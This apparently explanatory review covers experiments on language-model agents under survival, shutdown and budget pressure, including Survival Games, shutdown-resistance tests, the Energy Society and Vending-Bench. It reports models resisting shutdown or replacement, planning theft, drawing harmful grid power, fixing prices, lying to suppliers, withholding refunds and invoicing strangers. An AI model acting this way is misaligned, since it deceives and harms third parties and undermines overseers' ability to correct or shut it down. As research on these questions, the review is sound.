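In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a robot servant in an isolated town with its owner and another person. A language model controlled the robot, and GPT-4o played the two humans. Each agent began with 15 units of food and could get more only from the others. An agent needed three units a day to stay fully fed, and a healthy agent would die after a day without food. The researchers told the robot in its prompt that avoiding death was always its top priority and that it was possible to rob or steal from others.

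Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek models often hoarded while OpenAI's showed restraint. But although 15 units of food was enough for five full days, the robots died after 1.3 to 3.3 days on average, with 8 to 12 units left. The humans also died with food left. The agents died from poor meal planning, not scarcity, and some of the apparent hoarding may have been a failure to eat.

The difference in conduct is also smaller than it sounds. DeepSeek-R1 committed 13 violations across three runs, 11 of spying and 2 of deception. No robot stole food or hurt anyone. When the researchers switched on a safeguard that automatically fed starving agents who still had food, the four models they tested lived for six or seven days and committed no violations.

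A harsher test gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other person 100. The researchers collected only the robot's plan for the first day, ten times per model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. o4-mini's plans contained two thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. Adding an ethics prompt removed all the violations.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) ran a better-controlled test. Four agents using the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each needing one unit of power per turn to stay active. They could draw from a shared battery, give power to one another or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. Their prompt included a warning that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that using it directly harmed people.

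In the scarcest condition, all four agents could survive by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other two conditions, they started with enough power to reach the end without drawing any. Scarcity substantially increased grid use in nearly half of the 11 models, which is good evidence that those models responded to the budget. Other models used the grid even when they had plenty of power, up to 36 times in one simulation, so a need for power can't explain their behaviour.

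Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, but it also shared little or no power. It had shared energy in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials, but sharing was harder in this simulation because agents first had to meet at a particular table. How generous a model looks can therefore depend on the simulation.

### A survival heuristic or a familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami think that models pick up survival heuristics, or habits of putting survival first, from the human text they learn to predict. They also suggest that survival pressure could help align agents with society.

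Another explanation is that the model continues a familiar story. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a dialogue agent plays whatever character its prompt and conversation suggest. One familiar character from science fiction is the AI system that attacks people to protect itself.

They compare this with a game of 20 questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. In the same way, a model could write a plea for its life without any lasting aim to survive. However, their account focuses on models before reinforcement learning, and later training may give a model more stable tendencies.

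An agent following a survival heuristic should do what actually keeps it running, while the behaviour of an agent playing a role should depend more on the setting and the character. GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" fits role-playing, although Masumori and Ikegami take it as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real instinct. SurvivalBench also supports role-playing, since models chose harm more often as autonomous operations controllers than as ethical monitors. The robots in *Survival Games* are perhaps the clearest example, since they watched their neighbours for chances to get extra food yet starved with their own food uneaten.

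The effect of scarcity on Mohammadi and Yavari's agents fits a heuristic better than role-play, because the warning about the grid stayed the same while the budget changed. Role-play is still possible, though, since a model playing a desperate character should also behave worse as its power runs out.

Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that once an agent can act through tools, it matters less whether the agent is protecting itself or playing a character that does. The accounts FinBot-7 overwrote are lost in either case.

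### Tests on newer models

There seems to be no direct rerun of the two-agent trial on models from 2026, but several studies put newer models under related pressure.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* tested 23 models by having each judge the same upgrade twice, once as the current system and once as its replacement. A model answering at random would favour its own role both times in 25% of scenarios. GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

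The researchers also asked models to judge the same figures as outsiders. The most biased models usually gave the same advice in the role of the replacement as they did as outsiders, but not in the role of the current system. The bias therefore came mainly from resisting replacement. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one cut the rate for Qwen3-30B-Thinking from 33.2% to 16.7%. A low rate does not always reflect good judgement, because in a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker models.

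Rehm's fishing agents also favoured themselves when they voted on removing members. Agents built on seven of the eight models voted more often for removal laws they had proposed when the law would remove another agent. Agents built on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% of the time when they named the proposer.

The wording of the ballot changed these votes a lot under severe scarcity but little when fish were ample. With ample fish, approval of an agent's own removal differed by at most 9 percentage points across five versions of the wording. The effect of the wording therefore depended on scarcity, which makes it hard to treat the two as rival causes.

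Experiments with real shutdown commands often suggest that models resist in order to finish the task rather than to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews one in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that continuing with a list of maths problems would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to comply, and also when they were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a strong survival heuristic, the news that they would be wiped should have increased their resistance.

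*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into 150 recorded software tasks and tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The reasons they gave included doubts about the request and a wish to finish the work, although many gave no reason.

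One request, similar to an upkeep limit, told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once. Without the signature check, agents failed to comply with this request in 20.6% of cases on one set of tasks and 31.1% on another, more often than with any other request. In a run with the signature check, Kimi K3 responded to the warning by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Biyani and colleagues suggest that agents can mistake an order to stop for pressure to finish. The agents could not prevent the request from arriving, so the test does not show whether they would have tried.

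## Language models that pay for every token

Coding agents lost nothing by ignoring the token warning that Biyani and colleagues sent them. In *The Energy Society*, a simulation that Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and Galke Poech released in July 2026, agents use energy for every token they generate and stop running when their energy runs out.

### How the simulation charges for thinking

Five agents, all small language models, share an environment for 30 rounds, each representing a day. Twelve jobs are available every day, all multiple-choice exam questions. A correct answer earns 200 units of energy on an easy job, 500 on a medium one and 800 on a hard one. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the energy.

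Each day has three phases. In the discussion phase, every agent recommends an action for each agent, including itself. In the decision phase, each agent chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. In the action phase, agents that chose a job see the answer options and try to solve it. Tokens use up energy in all three phases. An idle agent loses 10 units plus the energy for the tokens it uses to discuss and decide, so most of an agent's upkeep goes to working out what to do.

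The charge for each call to a model is:

cost = 0.015 × *T* × *S*^0.5

*T* is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, and *S* is its size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). For a 4-billion-parameter model, 1,000 tokens cost 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units, and for a 9-billion-parameter model they cost 45. The payment for an easy job therefore covers about 6,700 tokens from the smaller model and 4,400 from the larger one.

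The researchers tell the agents in the prompt how much energy their tokens use and that staying active is their primary motivation, so this goal comes from the instructions. They also give each agent a second goal, which is to maximise its own energy under competition or the total energy of all the agents under cooperation. The researchers ran every version five times under each condition.

### Larger models and the price of a token

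Under competition, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones always ran out of resources, Qwen3-8B after 14 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B after about 5. Only a donation can revive an agent, and no agent donated.

Qwen3.5-9B spent about 451 units per round, so it had to solve a medium job nearly every day to break even. The smaller models spent between 104 and 140 units and could break even on less than one easy job a day.

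Hansen and colleagues then removed the size penalty by changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0. The larger models still used the most energy, but no agent ran out under cooperation or competition. Every model earned more than it spent on average, which contradicts the abstract's claim that larger models spend more than they gain even without the penalty. The margin was narrowest for Qwen3.5-9B under cooperation, where it earned 1.03 units for each unit spent, compared with 1.51 under competition.

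This change did more than treat the models equally. It cut the price of 1,000 tokens to 15 units for everyone, which is half the old price for the smaller models and a third of it for Qwen3.5-9B. Dividing each agent's spending by its price gives roughly how many tokens it used per round under competition:

| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens, with penalty | Tokens per round, with penalty | Tokens per round, without penalty |
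|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

The agents used almost the same number of tokens at both rates of energy use per token. They had access to the rate, and the larger models were running out of energy, but there is no sign that the agents shortened their reasoning to save it. The larger models failed because they wrote at length regardless of the rate, and under the baseline rules this used a lot of energy.

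Qwen3.5-9B used about twice as many tokens as Qwen3.5-4B, from the same family, but two larger models are too few to show that size causes this habit. Stronger models can also be more economical. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight much more capable models on 500 real software problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Kimi-K2 cost the most and solved the fewest problems. The models ranked similarly by token use on problems they all solved and problems none of them solved, so heavy use seems to depend more on the model than on the problem.

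The simulation also leaves out a large part of the real cost, because it charges only for tokens a model generates. In the software tasks, most of the cost came from tokens the models read, since an agent rereads its growing history at every step. Memory is free in the Energy Society, but it would add to the cost of running a deployed agent.

### Giving energy away to revive others

Cooperation changed how the agents used their energy. Donations made up 29% of Gemma4-E4B's actions, and three of the other models donated occasionally. Almost all the donations went to the two larger models, which each received about six per run. The average time active rose from 14 to 19 rounds for one of these models and from 5 to 10 for the other.

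The donations hurt the donors. Gemma4-E4B, which never ran out under competition, ran out in two of the five cooperative runs, and Qwen3.5-4B ran out in one. Together, the five agents totaled about 112 active rounds per run under cooperation and 109 under competition, so the donations mostly moved activity from some agents to others.

The donations were also a poor way to pursue the agents' stated goal of maximising the group's total energy. The larger models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so reviving them probably reduced that total. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the donors were trying to preserve the group's ability to earn energy.

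Agents that gave away too much energy may have knowingly sacrificed themselves, even though the prompt had put staying active first, or they may have misjudged how much they would need. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling donors, before they commit, how many days their remaining energy would last. The donations seem to have been rescues rather than general sharing, because agents made none in the runs without a size penalty, where no agent ran out of energy.

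### Changing one rule at a time

Other versions kept the size penalty and changed something else. These are the results under competition:

| Version | Rounds active, Qwen3-8B | Rounds active, Qwen3.5-9B | Share of attempts on hard jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0 | 5.2 | 38% |
| No discussion | 27.2 | 15.6 | 20% |
| No memory | 15.2 | 12.6 | 57% |
| Six jobs a day instead of 12 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 33% |

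Removing the discussion phase tests whether talking is worth the tokens it uses. For the larger models it was not, since they lasted much longer without it. Without discussion, several agents attempted the same job about 21 times per run, up from about 13, which the researchers take as evidence that discussion helps agents coordinate. But more agents were also still active and able to choose the same job. In the runs without a size penalty, where all five agents stayed active and could talk, such clashes were nearly as common, at about 19 per run.

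Without memory of earlier rounds, agents chose more hard jobs, and their results varied more. Gemma4-E4B ran out of resources in one competitive run, while Qwen3-8B lasted to the end of one. But on average, four of the five models earned slightly more per unit spent than in the baseline. Memory seems to have made agents more cautious without increasing their earnings, though caution is still useful when repeated failures can end an agent's operation.

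The three smaller models again stayed active throughout the competition condition, which was meant to create scarcity by halving the number of jobs. The six remaining jobs still offered 3,000 units of energy a day, enough for all five agents, which had used about 1,150 between them in the baseline. The agents were limited by their ability to answer the questions.

The last version let agents sabotage a job so that it yielded nothing. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across five competitive runs. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up 10 units of energy and the day's action and brought in no energy. By contrast, GPT-4o's attacks in the two-agent trial could gain it the victim's energy. Agents in the Energy Society were more willing to compete when doing so took little energy. Under competition, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals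 while leaving themselves out of it, and some asked for donations.

All of these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and five runs per version leave wide margins of error. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 14 rounds in the baseline, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The researchers also did not include an agent that guessed quickly, which might do quite well. The questions come from a test with up to ten options each, so a random guess at a hard job would earn about 80 units on average if nobody else solved it.

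### When running out has no consequences

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) builds a similar society with GPT and DeepSeek models and includes a version in which energy doesn't matter. Six agents start with 38 units of energy each and use 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to the model. Three cybersecurity tasks are available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents also elect an officeholder, who in some versions assigns the tasks.

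The agents earned too little from tasks to sustain themselves. In the 12 main runs, they earned 944 units, but their calls to the model alone used about 1,470. The average agent lasted about 11 days, while an agent that did nothing would have lasted more than 12 on its starting energy.

In four further runs, Zhang and Shang removed the sentence that told agents to survive. Agents still made 14 transfers that let a recipient cover its next daily charge, compared with 12 in matched runs that had the sentence. In four other runs, balances stayed visible but running out had no effect, and transfers of any kind fell from 41 to 1. This second setup is close to the zero-upkeep control that most studies lack. The results suggest that the agents gave energy because others needed it, not because the prompt mentioned survival.

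The evidence is weaker than those totals suggest, because 39 of the 40 missing transfers came from two pairs of runs with GPT models. The DeepSeek agents had hardly shared in the first place. Agents still competed for tasks when energy had no effect, with 89 contested elections in the four runs, so the need for upkeep can't have been their only reason for wanting work.

### Do agents know how much they have left?

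Agents that ignore the price of tokens might still manage a fixed budget. Researchers have tested this on ordinary tasks that limit what an agent can use but don't instruct it to stay active. Some agents stop too early and others too late.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Raising the limit from 30 searches to 100 increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's use only from 13.8 searches per question to 14.2. It often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

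In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into reusable tools that take few resources to run. They ran out of tokens before submitting their work in 21 of 60 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early.

Models may use too many tokens partly because they are bad at predicting how many they will need. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated the tokens they would need for a software problem, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Prediction is difficult partly because token use varies between attempts. When the same model tried the same problem four times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest.

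Agents' predictions of the resources they need do not reliably improve once work is under way. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without being told to economise, then showed each model its own record up to a given step. The model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on four kinds of task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

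An agent that pays for its own upkeep could lose a lot this way, because it would keep spending on work that will never earn anything. Even late warnings have some value, though. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model called it impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The overall success rate would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded.

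### Prompting and training agents to budget

The simplest remedy is to show the agent how much of its budget is left. Liu and colleagues added a note after each search with the number of searches and page visits remaining. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of questions. With the note and a limit of 10 searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no note, and cost about a third less. The agents also received advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the gain may not come from the counts alone.

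Showing smaller models their remaining budget is not enough to keep them within it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two of the Energy Society's five models. The agents wrote code to operate simulated apps and saw their remaining budget at every turn. The 9B model finished 37% of tasks within the 36 steps allowed, and the 4B model finished 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the 9B model exceeded the limit more than half the time.

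The researchers then trained both models by reinforcement learning. Rewarding task success alone left them prone to overspending, so the researchers compared rewards that also depended on the budget. Four of them are shown here, with the average number of percentage points by which each fell short of the best method at a given budget:

| Treatment of overspending | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The run stops when the budget is gone | 7.6 |
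| The run continues, but success after overspending earns 0 | 3.3 |
| Any overspending earns −1 | 6.0 |
| Penalty depends on how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.9 |

The fixed penalty of −1 generally kept agents within budget best, but they solved fewer tasks in time, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. Cutting runs off worked worst of the four methods, because training can only discourage the actions that go over budget if the run continues long enough to include them. Deactivating an agent at zero also cuts the run off, so it may be a poor way to teach budgeting.

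Trained agents adapted to their step budget. With only 10 steps, they made about 1.9 requests to the apps per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. They also coped with budgets they had not seen in training.

Teaching models to predict their resource use is harder. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy at judging whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. This is weak evidence of skill, because a much larger Qwen model solved only 7% of these puzzles, and always answering "impossible" would score 93% on runs like those. Even after further training, fewer than half of the ranges the small model gave for its remaining resource use contained the true value.

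Developers now build token budgets into their products. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows recent Claude models a countdown of their remaining tokens so they can finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, and a model may exceed it if stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing, so Anthropic advises customers to set a separate hard limit.

A hard spending limit needs its own estimate of what the next call will cost. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and tests a program outside the model that sets money aside before each call and refuses any call the remaining budget can't cover. A version that measured the whole message blocked the excess call before any money was spent, but a cruder version set aside too little when agents used tools.

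## Language models that run a business to stay solvent

Agents in the Energy Society earned their upkeep by answering exam questions, and they got immediate feedback on whether they had earned anything. An agent that runs a business has to spend money before it makes any, and a mistake may take weeks to show. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could cope with these delays by giving each one a simulated vending machine to run. Both work at Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that has since put language models in charge of real shops.

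### The fee and the score

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. It then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and estimates how strongly demand for each product depends on its price. Sales also vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week.

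A run lasts 2,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

The number of sales that cover the fee depends on the profit per item:

sales needed per day = daily fee / (price − wholesale cost)

A drink that costs $1.50 and sells for $2 earns 50 cents, so the agent has to sell four a day to cover the $2 daily fee. In the published results, a human volunteer who played for five hours sold 344 items in 67 simulated days and finished with $844, a gain of $344. Adding back the $134 paid in fees gives about $1.39 per item, so the volunteer needed to sell two a day and averaged five. GPT-4o mini set its prices too low and made roughly 58 cents per item, so it needed to sell three or four a day.

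Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and Andon Labs ends a run if the agent misses its fees for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may now overcharge, change the terms of a deal or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

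Agents also pay $100 per million tokens they generate, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Andon Labs says a model outputs 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If agents paid for all of them, they would owe $6,000 to $10,000 a year, or $16 to $27 a day. An agent with the volunteer's margin would need 13 to 21 sales a day to cover that and the fee. The real bill is probably smaller. With 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, that output would average at least 10,000 tokens per message, which seems too many for an agent that mostly checks stock and writes emails.

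### Agents that gave up with money in the bank

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs of the original test, far more than the volunteer, and o3-mini averaged $907. The other seven models averaged less than $600. Even the two best models sold nothing in their worst runs.

The failures usually began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. It told its helper to do this on the morning of the supplier's confirmed arrival date, but the goods often came later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but many of the agents treated the error as a serious failure and never recovered.

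In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got the rules wrong, treating ten days without a sale as failure. It announced that it was closing the business, then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When reminded to continue, it insisted that the business was dead. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for nearly eight months.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It threatened the supplier every day, and by the end it was demanding more than $30,000 and allowing one second for a reply. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote about using its tools instead of using them.

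Much of this text sounds like panic about going out of business, but the agents' actions did nothing to keep their businesses going. An agent that stops trading when it can still pay months of fees does not seem driven to survive. Backlund and Petersson doubt that running out of memory explains the failures. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and agents with a longer memory did worse than those with a shorter one.

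### A year of trading

Newer models can usually keep a business going. Andon Labs reports that the best ones use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The table combines its leaderboard with three later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which it posted in September:

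| Model | Runs | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $7,524 |

With so few runs, the order of models ranked next to each other means little. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, but Andon Labs gives error margins of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7.

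Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. The only human result Andon Labs has published, though, is the volunteer's $844 in the easier original game.

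Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, often through mistakes typical of far weaker models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid about twice as much for its stock and often left the vending machine mostly empty. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting. At the highest setting, it generated about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result.

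### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent has its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores them individually. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so agents have an incentive to agree on prices and then to undercut one another.

Suppose two machines sell a drink that costs $1 wholesale, and customers buy ten a day. If both charge $2, each sells five and earns $5. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it takes nearly all the sales and earns about $9. But if they keep undercutting each other until the price is $1.10, each earns 50 cents a day, which doesn't cover the $2 fee.

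Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record when it came out in February 2026. It averaged $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, used deceptive and power-seeking tactics to get ahead, including forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds and using control over a rival's supplies to dictate its prices.

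GPT-5.5 showed in April that an agent could win without dirty tactics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes the model, publicised its Arena win over Opus 4.7 and said it had used clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in the result, but GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices in Andon Labs' later tests, which supports part of his claim.

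Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and did not find any of the earlier deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it reasoned that the simulation did not forbid this, then reached an agreement and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. When it refused to engage in misconduct, it seemed to do so because it might be punished. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

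Opus 4.8's lower earnings seem to come from the mistakes that Andon Labs lists rather than from its honesty, because a model can keep its machine full and avoid scams without lying to anyone.

Deception and power-seeking reappeared in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model made up a cheaper competing offer while bargaining with a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Across five Arena runs, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It had called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". It still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either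 direction would occur about 10% of the time.

The July competition put Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with an average balance of $11,182, but that figure is the model's average from running a machine alone, which put it at the top of the leaderboard at the time.

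TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It recognised that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models.

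All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers, though none colluded. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530, while the other two models averaged about $8,000 each.

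Misconduct didn't reliably predict success in these results. GPT-5.5 won without fixing prices, Fable 5 fixed prices and lost, and GPT-6 Sol deceived its suppliers and won. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the related point that final balances give little information about why an agent succeeded. The paper describes a larger vending test and lists several other tests set in online stores and a supermarket.

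### Misconduct for profit or for solvency

The lies and cartels can't be attributed solely to the need to stay in business. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 stops operating if it can't pay its fee, but it is also told to maximise its profits, and told that Andon Labs will judge it "solely on your bank account balance". An agent with no fee to pay would have the same reason to cheat. FinBot-7, which faked its company's accounts under threat of dismissal, raised a similar problem.

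Andon Labs could separate the two explanations by varying the goal and the threat independently:

| | An unpaid fee ends the run | No fee, and nothing ends the run early |
|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise its balance | Profit and solvency | Profit only |
| Told to keep customers supplied at fixed prices | Solvency only | Neither |

If agents lie to suppliers and withhold refunds as often in the "profit only" version as in the current one, the need to stay solvent isn't the cause. The need to stay solvent is the cause if they do these things in the "solvency only" version but not when they have neither pressure. The agents should start with little money, or the threat of insolvency will hardly matter to them.

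The cost of staying active probably hardly matters to the best models now. Opus 4.6's average final balance would pay the $2 daily fee for about 11 years, and would cover even the highest estimate of the token bill for around nine months. Opus 4.8 threatened a rival with a price war, saying that it had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first. Some agents may have colluded early in a run, when they were still poor and a price war could have ruined them. Andon Labs could use its existing records to check whether the number of false statements per email changes with an agent's balance.

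In the nearest published experiment, which is in the original paper, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with different fees and starting balances, five times each, and compared how many items it sold. It sold significantly fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500, and every run with a $5 fee ended within 100 days. Removing the fee did not raise sales, perhaps because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day and the fee had pushed it to trade. These tests used one weak model and did not measure misconduct.

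There is better evidence that a profit goal is enough by itself. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. The models used about $2,800 of computing, but their bank accounts fell by only $360 in total, so the company evidently paid for the computing and the agents had almost no upkeep. Even so, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices for $12,350 of work they had not requested. It had run into limits on its email accounts and reasoned that Stripe, the payment company, would deliver invoices for it. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them repeated advertisements.

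The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Each model ran only once, so the test can't show how common any of this is. But a model did send invoices to real people without any threat of running out of money.

Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded misbehavior, and then look for ways to justify it. Many models also suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real, which makes it harder to predict how it would treat real customers.

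### Project Vend and other real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius, in charge. According to an excerpt that Anthropic published, the prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Unlike the ruthless traders in the Arena, Claudius let its customers take advantage of it. Anthropic's employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For a time, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. When the shop lost money, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the agent rather than shutting it down.

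The shop did better in the second phase. The Decoder reports that its weekly results turned positive after heavy losses in April and May 2025. Stress balls sold well and made a profit, but the shop lost 50% on each branded hat despite moderate demand. The agents were still easy to persuade. One employee got them to agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and a colleague had to point out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

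Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine much harder. The agent running it started with $1,000 and had a second agent as its chief executive. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists also persuaded it to give away its whole stock.

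Claudius began on a much older model than those in the 2026 Arena. Its customers could also chat with it and plan together, while simulated customers mostly buy things or ask for refunds. Because of these differences, we can't conclude that agents are ruthless in simulations and generous in real life.

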